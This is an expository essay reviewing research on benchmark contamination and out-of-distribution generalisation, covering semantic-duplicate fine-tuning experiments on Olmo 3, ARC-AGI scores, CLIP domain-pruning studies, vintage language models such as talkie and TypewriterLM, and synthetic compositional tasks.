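One benchmark was a set of 250 murder mysteries from MuSR, in which the model reads a long story and decides which of two suspects is guilty. Each story comes from a logical outline of the suspects' means, motive and opportunity. The researchers made semantic duplicates by writing a new story from the same outline, sometimes after changing facts that did not affect the answer. For ZebraLogic, they reworded puzzles, shuffled clues or replaced categories such as colours with shapes. For MBPP, they reworded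 the problems and wrote different programs.

For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies of the model on the non-duplicate texts in Olmo 3's data with embeddings most similar to the benchmark's. They also tested the models on a control benchmark meant to require similar skills.

| Benchmark and fine-tuning data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR: none | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
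| MuSR: exact duplicates | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR: semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3–29.8% |
| MuSR: similar non-duplicates | – | 65.3–68.6% | 25.1–26.7% |
| ZebraLogic: none | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic: exact duplicates | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic: semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% | 49.3–50.7% |
| ZebraLogic: similar non-duplicates | – | 22.9% | – |
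| MBPP: none | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP: exact duplicates | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP: semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| MBPP: similar non-duplicates | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, whether the duplicates were exact or semantic. On MBPP, exact duplicates helped mainly with the seen questions, while semantic duplicates helped with both halves. On ZebraLogic, only exact duplicates clearly helped, and the most heavily altered puzzles made the model worse. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the puzzles.

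Fine-tuning on similar texts that were not duplicates barely changed the MuSR and MBPP scores and lowered the ZebraLogic score. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that a shared topic does not explain the gains. But duplicates of particular questions don't explain the MuSR result either, because the model improved just as much on mysteries that had no duplicates in the fine-tuning data. It probably learned how to solve this kind of mystery. The "similar" texts could not have taught it that, because the researchers had found nothing like a MuSR mystery in the parts of Olmo 3's data they searched.

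Some of the gain also came from learning to reason like Claude, the stronger model that wrote the worked solutions. In a shorter run with solutions by the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, scores after fine-tuning were 81.3% to 82.5%, compared with 85.8% to 87.1% with Claude's solutions.

### The experiment at a realistic rate

Half a benchmark is an unrealistic amount of contamination, so Spiesberger and colleagues estimated a natural rate. About 40% of the texts they sampled from the most similar 0.1% were duplicates of the MBPP problem in question:

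0.4 × 0.001 = 4 in 10,000

They then fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples from Olmo 3's post-training data. In the contaminated version, they replaced 500 examples with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries. In a third version, they used exact copies instead. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the other 125 mysteries was as follows.

| Model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
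|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates raised accuracy on unseen mysteries by 10 to 11 points compared with the clean version. The result is weakest for Olmo 3, whose clean and contaminated versions scored about the same after five passes. The later gap arose partly because the clean version's accuracy fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. For both Qwen models, the contaminated version was already clearly ahead after five passes.

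It is doubtful that this rate is natural. It comes from MBPP, while the search found no duplicates of MuSR mysteries. If it held across all 350 million texts, there would be 140,000 duplicates of each MBPP problem, which seems too many even for tasks as basic as calculating the volume of a sphere. The model also saw each duplicate ten times, once in each pass through the data. The experiment shows that a small share of practice questions can raise a score, but it doesn't establish how much soft contamination has raised any model's published scores.

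### Is the improvement shallow?

Spiesberger and colleagues describe the pattern as shallow generalisation, meaning that a model improves on unseen questions from the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks. Similarly, a student who practises one exam board's past papers might improve on that board's next paper but not on another board's. Showing shallow generalisation requires both a gain on the unseen questions and evidence that related abilities did not improve. The experiments provide good evidence of the gain, at least for MuSR.

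The evidence that nothing else improved is much weaker, because it depends on the control benchmarks. For MuSR, the control was TrueDetective, another set of mysteries. Olmo 3 got 28% right, and guessing would give about 24%. A model can improve a lot at easy mysteries and still fail nearly all of the hard ones. The contaminated version of Qwen3 did improve modestly on TrueDetective.

The control for ZebraLogic was ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles discussed below. Nobody would expect practice at logic puzzles to teach a model science, so an unchanged ARC-Challenge score is little evidence of whether the model became better at logic.

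HumanEval, the control for MBPP, was the best of the three controls because it was the only one that was similar to its benchmark and left room for improvement. It consists of short Python problems, about half of which Olmo 3 could already solve. When the training data included semantic duplicates of MBPP, the model's HumanEval score rose from 55.3% to 67.0%, a gain of about twice the standard error. This is evidence against shallow generalisation. If HumanEval is too similar to MBPP for the gain to count, then a flat score would not have shown that generalisation was shallow either.

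The model may in effect have seen some of the questions in the "unseen" halves too. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, found that all the commonly used benchmarks they examined contained near-duplicate questions, or questions that gave away the answer to another. If a random split put some near-duplicates in opposite halves, part of the gain on the "unseen" half would come from this overlap.

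### Practising for the test

Developers often train models on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, without including any test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task". Unlike contamination, it breaks no rule. The Olmo team did this with 100 variations on each training problem from the MATH benchmark. Training on the MuSR duplicates is another example if the model is tested on the other half of the mysteries.

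Training on the kind of task a test uses makes comparisons between models misleading, since one model may outscore another only because it has had more of this training. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave older and newer models the same additional training on relevant tasks before testing them, and much of the newer models' advantage disappeared. Equalising the training makes the ranking fairer, but the scores then measure how well each model does after training on the task, not how it handles an unfamiliar kind of task.

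Researchers can also design a benchmark to control how the training tasks relate to the test tasks. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, tests whether AI agents learn from experience. Each group of tasks has five for training and five for testing, all set in the same simulated business. The training tasks each involve some of the business's rules, and the test tasks combine these rules in new ways. If the training tasks demonstrated the whole test procedure, an agent could improve by reusing a template. If they had nothing in common with the test, failing to improve would not show that the agent was unable to learn. The MuSR experiment lacks this control, because the seen and unseen mysteries share a type of outline.

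Developers may not mind if a model succeeds because it trained on similar tasks. Someone who needs a nested list flattened doesn't care how the model learned to do it. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that one way to make a useful model is to bring every common task into the training distribution. But they say developers who do this should state openly that the usual separation of training and test data no longer holds, and that even very good interpolation may not be equivalent to out-of-distribution generalisation.

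### Contamination can fade

Bordt and colleagues found that a copy of a test question in the training data can lose its effect on accuracy during a long training run. They added exact copies of benchmark questions to the data for small models and compared accuracy on those questions with accuracy on questions they had kept out. They measured training in multiples of "Chinchilla", an earlier team's recommendation of about 20 training tokens per parameter.

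When a model with 774 million parameters was trained on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, including four copies of each test question raised its accuracy from 49.2% to 64.8%. The effect faded with further training on new text. In one experiment, the researchers included up to 144 copies of each question early in a smaller model's training. After further training on five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of clean data, the model did no better on those questions than on new ones.

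They also took a partly trained OLMo-7B, an ancestor of Olmo 3, and trained it on four copies of several benchmarks. Accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on average, but 87% of that gain disappeared after 13% of the remaining training.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard setting that slightly shrinks every parameter at each training step. If γ is the learning rate and λ the decay setting, the direct contribution of an early update shrinks over T steps to a fraction

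w = (1 − γ₁λ) · (1 − γ₂λ) · … · (1 − γ_Tλ)

With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, for example, about 5% remains after 100,000 steps. Bordt and colleagues calculate that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the data from the first 40% of its training. This is an estimate, because early data also influence later updates. In their experiments, models forgot faster than weight decay alone would predict.

Modern models train for long enough that the effect of early copies of a test question can fade. Olmo 3's smaller version saw about 42 times the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens in pretraining, so a few copies early in the web data probably had little effect on its final score. This doesn't apply to the ZebraLogic copies, which were in the last training stage and had no long run of new text after them.

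It may not cover semantic duplicates well either. The experiments used only exact copies. Questions spread evenly through training had a stronger effect than those concentrated near the start or the end, and duplicates of basic programming problems appear in every stage of Olmo 3's training. A model could forget the wording of each duplicate and still retain the method they share.

### Newly written questions

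Another way to avoid contamination is to write new questions. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, about a thousand school mathematics problems in the style of GSM8K. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets, good evidence that they were not just recalling memorised answers. But because GSM1k deliberately matched GSM8K, it could not show how they would perform on an unfamiliar kind of mathematics.

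LiveCodeBench, also from 2024, collects programming competition problems with their publication dates, so researchers can limit a test to problems published after a model's training cutoff. This rules out copies of the published problem but not semantic duplicates, because a new problem can need an algorithm that programmers have used for decades. Among the CodeForces pairs, the most common kind of duplicate was a problem stated differently but with the same algorithm.

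### ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI benchmarks take novelty further, because their designers try to give every task its own rule. A task in ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) write in *ARC Prize 2025* that nobody should be able to practise for a particular task before seeing it. The organisers publish some tasks for practice and keep others private for scoring.

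Private test questions may still resemble what a model has practised. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, describes how a developer could have a model invent millions of puzzles, solve them and check the answers with software, then train on the successful reasoning. Most private puzzles would then closely resemble at least one practice puzzle. The foundation believes that developers have done this for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether intentionally or not.

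The direct evidence concerns the puzzles' format, which represents colours as numbers. The foundation gave Gemini 3 Deep Think only the numbers, without mentioning ARC-AGI or colours, but in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, as the benchmark does. ARC-AGI material was therefore very probably in the training data. But the practice tasks are public and meant for learning, so this doesn't show that the model had trained on private tasks or on millions of invented ones.

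We do know this for some systems. The winner of the 2025 competition, which scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, relied heavily on artificial puzzles. CompressARC, a small network with no pretraining, trained only on the puzzle it was solving, so contamination was impossible. It solved 20% of the evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and 4% in ARC-AGI-2.

Scores have since risen sharply. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, with a best score of 91.25%, in results the foundation released on 4 December 2026. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026), who developed one of the entries, reports a score of 87.22% on the public leaderboard, using AI agents that write programs for each puzzle and test them. Testing lets an agent reject a remembered rule that doesn't fit, so this method relies less on having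 seen the same puzzle. Practice on similar puzzles could still help the agent find good programs to try.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games that have no instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, rules and goal. To check that two games were different, the designers compared the lengths of programs that solve them. If one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined, the games were probably too similar. For example, two games that each need 100 lines would fail this check if a single program of 90 lines solved both. The designers also concluded that private tasks should be out of distribution relative to the public examples, because practice on public tasks helps less when the private ones differ in kind.

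In March 2026, the best models scored below 1% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, while people could solve all of them. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, which carries forward only the notes the model selects, and 99.9% in one that also keeps its earlier reasoning between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6.2 Astra later reached 100% in the second set-up, Faisal reports. OpenAI had already tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by changing two settings so that it retained its reasoning and condensed long histories, as the company explains in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Much of the early failure was therefore a problem of memory between moves, so the low scores were poor evidence that models could not handle new situations.

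The high scores are better evidence that they can. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and that it wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games in its own shorthand. Astra seems to have worked out the games while playing them. However, some of the games are public, and OpenAI had months in which it could have trained models on similar games. We can't tell from a score how much such practice contributed.

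### What a true hold-out would require

Spiesberger and colleagues say that nobody has tried a true hold-out for large language models. They mean a strict separation of training and test data, verified in a public training corpus, with both copies and semantic duplicates removed. A test dated later than the training data doesn't meet this standard. Neither does a private test set, because nobody outside the company can check it against the training data.

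The standard theory of learning requires only that test examples be fresh draws from the training distribution, although strict separation of training and test content is sometimes presented as part of the theory. If many customers write "great product", that review will turn up in both the training and the test set, and the error estimate will still be correct for future customers. Excluding semantic duplicates from the test set instead measures how well a model performs on content that was not in its training data.

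Researchers have achieved strict separation on a small scale, for example with typos in TinyStories. For web text, it is hard to decide what to remove. Removing every rewording of an MBPP problem would still leave plenty of Python to learn from. If a shared algorithm also counts as a duplicate, developers would have to remove every program that flattens a list, finds common elements, or does any other task in the benchmark. The model would then lack much of what beginners learn in a programming course, and the test would measure whether it could reinvent those methods. Researchers would be holding out a domain instead of a list of questions, and would have to look for domain contamination, meaning any material of the kind they wanted to exclude.

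## Holding a whole domain or period out of the training data

A domain is material that people group together by a shared source, style, subject or period, such as sketches, Python programs or Victorian newspapers. Domain contamination can occur even when the training data contain no test item and no semantic duplicate of one. If a test is meant to show how a model handles sketches when it has never seen any, a single sketch in the training data contaminates it. Someone has to decide what counts as a sketch before they can check for this.

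### Two experiments on CLIP

The clearest experiments concern CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021 that learns from pictures and their captions. CLIP turns both into lists of numbers, and training makes each picture's list similar to its caption's list. To classify a new picture, researchers compare its list with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and choose the closest.

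Classifiers trained on ImageNet learned from about 1.3 million labelled pictures, nearly all of them photographs. They did badly on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains sketches of the same kinds of object, and on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions. Both test sets were out of distribution for these classifiers. CLIP, a later model, did well on such tests, but it had learned from hundreds of millions of web images, and the web contains many drawings. Fang and colleagues showed in 2022 that CLIP's success came mainly from what its training data contained, not from the amount of data or the training method. They did not identify which property of the data was responsible.

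Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether the training data contained close matches to the test images, using LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. About 3.1% of the test sketches had near-duplicates in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet. CLIP classified 35% of sketches correctly when LAION contained nothing similar, and up to 69% when it contained a duplicate.

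The researchers removed repeated images from LAION, which left about 200 million, and added the ImageNet photographs. They then used an embedding φ to compare images. For each test image t, they removed every LAION image x that was more similar to t than any ImageNet training image z was:

remove x if cos(φ(x), φ(t)) > the largest value of cos(φ(z), φ(t)) over all z

Researchers pruned a training set for CLIP so that the remaining images were no closer to the sketches in the ImageNet-Sketch test set than ImageNet's images were. They removed 8.3 million images this way, and 5.7 million in a separate version for ImageNet-R. When they trained CLIP from scratch on the pruned data, its accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch and from 72.9% to 69.5% on ImageNet-R. They expected an ImageNet classifier equally good at photographs to score only about 14% on the sketches. They concluded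 that close matches between training and test images explain little of CLIP's success, which they attributed to the scale and diversity of its data.

For a test sketch of a dog, the pruning removed the most similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of cats, and the researchers did not claim to have removed every sketch. They had considered removing the whole domain, but they could not decide what counted as a sketch, for instance whether to include tattoos or small sketches on objects in photographs.

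In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) classified pictures by texture. They counted a picture as natural if it kept fine texture, as photographs do, and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, as in most sketches and paintings. They labelled collages, photographs with large stylised elements and pictures that were mostly text as ambiguous.

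The researchers labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand, along with 1,000 from each of 12 test sets, and used the LAION labels to train and check automatic domain classifiers. They set the acceptance threshold so that 98% of accepted validation images were classified correctly. This produced one dataset of 57 million natural images and another of 16 million renditions, and left out almost two thirds of the original images. They also removed images of the wrong kind from the test sets.

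Even after the first study had pruned for six test sets at once, the classifiers showed that at least 6.4% of the remaining 187 million images were renditions, compared with at least 7.9% before pruning. By this count, the pruning had removed only about a quarter of the renditions.

The researchers then trained CLIP on different datasets of 57 million images each. The table gives the average accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

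| Training data | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural images, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million natural images, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random selection from LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one percentage point. The accuracy lost by training without renditions was about the same at every training set size from 4 million to 57 million images.

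The domain classifiers' mistakes probably don't explain the result. On a separate set of labelled images, the classifier for natural images was right 95% of the time, so nearly 3 million of the 57 million images might not be natural. Any renditions among them would have helped the model, so removing them should lower its score on renditions further.

### Why the two studies disagree

The 2024 paper concludes that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization", while the 2023 paper concludes that CLIP generalises far better than ImageNet models. Their measurements are compatible because the researchers held out different sets of images. CLIP can classify a sketch of a dog without a very similar sketch in its training data, but it does much worse when that data contains almost no renditions of anything.

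CLIP may generalise compositionally, combining what it learned about dogs from photographs with what it learned about sketches from drawings of other things. The 2023 paper leaves open whether this explains the result. If it does, a sketch of a dog would be a new combination of familiar parts for the model in the first study, but its style would be unfamiliar to the model trained only on natural images.

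The word "illusion" overstates the second result. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above guessing, so the model learned something about drawings from natural images alone. Models trained on more natural images also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

### Removing a construction or a subject from text

Grammatical constructions are among the easier things to hold out of a text corpus, because software can find most examples of them. For example, researchers can remove the sentences in which a prepositional phrase follows the subject, train a model on the rest, and test whether it prefers "the keys to the cabinet are" to "the keys to the cabinet is". In *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) filtered a wide range of constructions out of the training text for two types of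 neural network, and both did surprisingly well on the constructions they had not seen.

In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied how models learn phrases such as "a beautiful five days", in which "a" unusually comes before a plural. Small models trained without any sentences of this kind still learned the construction better than altered versions such as "a five beautiful days". Further experiments, which removed other material from the training data, suggested that the models had generalised from related phrases such as "a few days".

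As with CLIP, it matters how the held-out domain is defined. The models' training data contained no examples of the exact construction, but it did contain related constructions, just as CLIP's contained sketches of cats. If the domain were defined as every phrase that combines "a" with a plural, the first filtered corpus would count as contaminated.

Removing a subject can have a more lasting effect. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models lacked the dangerous knowledge but did no worse in unrelated areas. They also resisted relearning it during further training on up to 300 million tokens about the subject, though they could still use the information when it was in the prompt. Grammar and facts probably differ because ordinary text contains many constructions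 related to a rule of grammar, whereas a specific technical fact may not follow from anything else in the corpus.

### Models trained on old text

Programming would be hard to filter out of web text because code and discussions of it are scattered across many pages. Vintage language models avoid this problem because they are trained only on text from before a chosen date. If the documents are dated correctly, the training data contains nothing about later inventions, and nobody has to list those inventions to exclude them.

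In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a vintage model with 13 billion parameters, which they released in April 2026. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose this cutoff because works from 1930 and earlier are out of copyright in the United States. For comparison, they trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computation on FineWeb, a collection of web pages.

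Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and numeracy, but worse on average across standard benchmarks, especially on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, so about half of it came from questions about things talkie's training data could not have covered.

The rest of the gap is harder to interpret because the twins' data differ in more than date. The project's developers, talkie-lm, warn in notes published with the model's code that the mix of subjects differs significantly. Text quality differs too, because all the old text came from scans of printed pages, and the software that turned these into text made many mistakes. In separate experiments, models trained on such text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised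 this to 70%.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, separated the effects of a test's subject and its wording. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They used HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model chooses the most plausible ending to a description of an everyday scene. They first removed questions about modern subjects, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite some of the rest in an older setting and style. For example, "baking cookies" became "baking biscuits at the hearth".

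| Model | Original questions | Modern subjects removed | Rewritten in older style |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 36.1% | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-1900 (text up to 1900) | 32.3% | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| talkie | 49.8% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern text) | 65.9% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2 XL (modern text) | 48.8% | 48.2% | 41.2% |

Removing modern subjects hardly changed the scores. Rewriting the questions lowered the modern models' scores by 12 and 7 points and raised two vintage models' scores by about 4 points. The rewritten set was smaller, so it may have been easier or harder, but that would normally move all the scores in the same direction. Much of the original test's difficulty for TypewriterLM therefore probably came from unfamiliar wording rather than from the reasoning involved.

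Old text can be unfamiliar to modern models in the same way. For *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 866 questions based on English texts from 1831 to 1930. They checked whether each model gave the authentic answer a higher probability than wrong or anachronistic ones. On fill-in-the-gap questions, talkie chose correctly 39.5% of the time and its modern twin 18.2%.

But when models had to write their own answers, the largest modern models did far better than talkie. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1 out of 100 on questions of knowledge and inference, while talkie's chat version scored 22.6. Training on the right period helped when two models were otherwise alike, but it didn't make up for talkie's much smaller scale and weaker ability to follow instructions.

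### Later text that slips in

Vintage models are "contamination-free by construction", as Levine and colleagues describe them, only if every date in the corpus is correct. Modern documents can enter the corpus with the wrong date, and old books can have new introductions or footnotes. Talkie's developers used a classifier to remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. When asked who was US president in 1936, the model correctly named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several of the laws he signed. It also produced some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

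TypewriterLM could answer questions about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced these two leaks to library records. The date in a journal's record can be the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s may carry a date from before 1913.

Researchers can look for leaks by measuring how improbable a model finds descriptions of historical events. The usual measure is

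bits per byte = −log₂ p(text) / number of bytes in the text

A per-byte score, unlike perplexity per token, allows comparisons between models that divide text into tokens differently. In plain English text, a byte is about one letter. Levine and colleagues applied this measure to nearly 5,000 events and found that talkie's score rose after 1930, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, before levelling off. Luo and colleagues found similar rises around the cutoff dates of several vintage models, while the score of a modern Llama model stayed flat. The cutoffs therefore affect scores on average, but an average over thousands of events would hardly change if a few had leaked into the training data.

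Luo and colleagues also asked the models about individual events, and a modern model judged the answers. By the more lenient of two standards, which did not require the correct year, talkie's chat version answered correctly for 53.3% of events before its cutoff and 0.9% of events after it. Of TypewriterLM's two chat versions, the one trained on about 1,000 examples scored 20.5% and 0.3%, and the one trained on about 288,000 scored 20.3% and 0.6%.

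Low leakage rates are less reassuring for models that recall little in general. Suppose a model recalls a leaked event as easily as an earlier one. We can then estimate the share of later events in its training data:

talkie: 0.9 / 53.3 ≈ 1.7%
TypewriterLM, 1,000 examples: 0.3 / 20.5 ≈ 1.5%
TypewriterLM, 288,000 examples: 0.6 / 20.3 ≈ 3.0%

Both versions of TypewriterLM showed knowledge of a smaller share of later events than talkie did, but this doesn't show that less leaked into TypewriterLM's data. The estimates are rough because each model gave fewer than ten answers showing such knowledge, and the two for TypewriterLM differ by a factor of two even though both versions had the same pretraining. The true share of later events that leaked could be higher than estimated, since a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents than an earlier one, or lower, since a model can sometimes guess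 a detail from the question.

Whether a small leak matters depends on the test. A page about Roosevelt would not help a model write Python, which dates from 1991. But Levine and colleagues also want to test whether vintage models can arrive at later inventions and discoveries, such as those in Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation. In that test, a single leaked document could contain the answer. If only 0.1% of talkie's training text were from after 1930, that would be 260 million tokens, or roughly 2,000 novels.

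Post-training can also bring in modern influence. Levine and colleagues first used material from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias to teach talkie to hold conversations. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers, and trained talkie on its conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, an earlier version wrote in the style of modern online lists. The version without post-training is therefore better evidence of what a model can learn from old text alone.

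Luo and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by allowing only answers whose words, apart from common function words, came from a particular old document. But Claude wrote the questions for their first 1,000 examples.

### Teaching Python to a model from 1930

Levine and colleagues tested whether vintage models could learn to program from examples. They gave pairs of vintage and modern models the problems in HumanEval, with randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem and needed only one to be correct. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 1% of them would have about a 63% chance of solving the problem. The vintage models still did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly as training compute increased. All their correct solutions were either simple one-line programs, such as adding two numbers,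 or small changes to examples in the prompt.

Talkie's most interesting solution was to a problem called decode_shift. The prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and Talkie had to write the function that decodes it. It copied the encoding function and changed "+ 5" to "− 5". Levine and colleagues say this suggests that it understood inverse functions.

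A random edit would probably not have worked, because the line has about 75 characters and each could become any of roughly 95 others. A hundred random single-character edits would include the right one less than 2% of the time. But a language model's edits are not random, and a minus sign is a natural substitute for a plus sign. Researchers could test whether talkie understood the task by keeping the same code and changing the description, for example to ask for a function that shifts letters further in the same direction. If talkie still replaced the plus with a minus, its success at decoding would be much weaker evidence of understanding.

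It is also debatable whether Python was still outside talkie's data. Python was absent from the training corpus unless some code leaked in, but the model's prompt contained Python, and models can learn a lot from a prompt without any change to their parameters. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes an extreme case, a network trained only on artificial sequences that infers what it knows of natural language from the prompt alone.

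The examples in talkie's prompt are therefore a small sample from the domain that the test was supposed to hold out. HumanEval also describes its problems in English, and text from before 1931 covers arithmetic, algebra and secret codes. The test measures how well a model can learn an unfamiliar notation from a few examples and connect it to ideas it already has. This is generalisation, but a more limited form than programming without having seen a program. Researchers could measure how much the prompt contributes by varying the number of examples and checking how much each correct solution differs from the most similar example.

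When a developer gave talkie much more Python, its disadvantage against its modern twin became small. In *talkie-1930-coder*, ricdomolm reports fine-tuning talkie on 100,000 records of software agents at work and testing it on 446 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in Python projects. The model solved 4.5% of them, and its modern twin solved 5.8% after the same fine-tuning. The difference is about as large as the combined uncertainty in the two scores.

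Python was in both models' training data by then, so this experiment no longer tests generalisation to an unseen domain. It suggests that pretraining on the web gave the twin little advantage once both had practised the task, much as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found for older and newer models. But both models failed more than 94% of the problems, so the test can't distinguish their abilities well. Larger vintage models may allow a better comparison. Levine and colleagues planned a GPT-3-level model for summer 2026 and estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

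## New combinations and new tasks in fully controlled training sets

Nobody can fully check a large historical corpus for leaks, and test prompts can reintroduce examples from a held-out domain, as talkie's did. Researchers can avoid both problems by inventing a small artificial language. They write a program that generates every training example and train a model from scratch only on its output. They then know the training distribution exactly, including which inputs have probability zero, and can test one kind of novelty at a time.

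Many of these experiments test compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of parts that the model saw separately in training. Almost every long text combines familiar words in a new way, so a language model that couldn't do this at all would be useless. Researchers disagree about how far the ability extends.

### Two operations on a string of letters

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) used an artificial language to study chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The language has two main operations, which act on strings of two to six letters. One shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA.

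Most problems name two operations to carry out in order. If the problem is to shift APPLE and then rotate it, the model should write NCCYR as its intermediate step and CCYRN as its answer. The table below shows four test conditions, each requiring two shifts in a row. A response counts as correct only if both the intermediate step and the answer are right.

| Condition | Pairs of operations in training | Correct responses |
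|---|---|---|
| In distribution | shift–shift | 100% |
| New composition | shift–rotate, rotate–shift, rotate–rotate | 0.01% |
| Partly out of distribution | shift–rotate | 0% |
| Out of distribution | rotate–rotate | 0% |

The failures followed a pattern. In the new-composition test, the intermediate step was right every time, but the final answer was almost always wrong. A model trained only on shift–rotate made a similar mistake when it had to shift HUSP twice. It correctly wrote UHFC after the first shift, but then named rotation as the next operation and answered HFCU, which is the correct rotation of UHFC.

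Even the 0.01% was probably luck. Shifting and rotating ANAN both give NANA, so a model that applies the wrong operation can still give the right answer. Of the 456,976 four-letter strings, 26 (about 0.006%) have this property.

The opposite happened when a model trained only on shift–rotate had to rotate first and then shift. It got every answer right but every intermediate step wrong. The order of these two operations doesn't affect the result, so a model that shifts APPLE first, contrary to the instructions, still reaches CCYRN. Zhao and colleagues then added an operation that reverses the string, which gives a different result depending on whether it comes before or after rotation. A model trained on rotate–reverse and tested on reverse–rotate got every step and every answer wrong.

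Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution, because models reproduce familiar patterns instead of reasoning logically. Their experiments do show that a model can reach a correct answer through wrong steps, or a wrong answer through correct steps. But little in the training data favoured reasoning over repeating patterns. In the new-composition condition, a shift in the first position was always followed by a rotation. A model that always rotated after a shift would therefore do as well in training as one that followed the instructions. Two operations allow only four possible pairs, so leaving out one pair removed all the evidence that could distinguish these rules.

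### Length, format and a little new data

The length tests have a similar weakness, because a model that has only seen four-letter answers has no evidence that answers can have five letters. A model trained only on four-letter strings got no string of two, three, five or six letters completely right. When it had to shift and rotate IGLLQ, it gave the four-letter answer TYYV instead of TYYDV. Models trained on problems with one fixed number of operations also failed on problems with any other number. Training on a mixture of lengths, or packing several examples into blocks of varying content, gave better results.

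In the format tests, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in the problem. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of altered symbols rose, and insertions reduced it most. Changes to the letters or the names of operations mattered more than changes elsewhere. Part of this effect is unavoidable, since replacing a letter with a meaningless symbol removes information needed for the answer.

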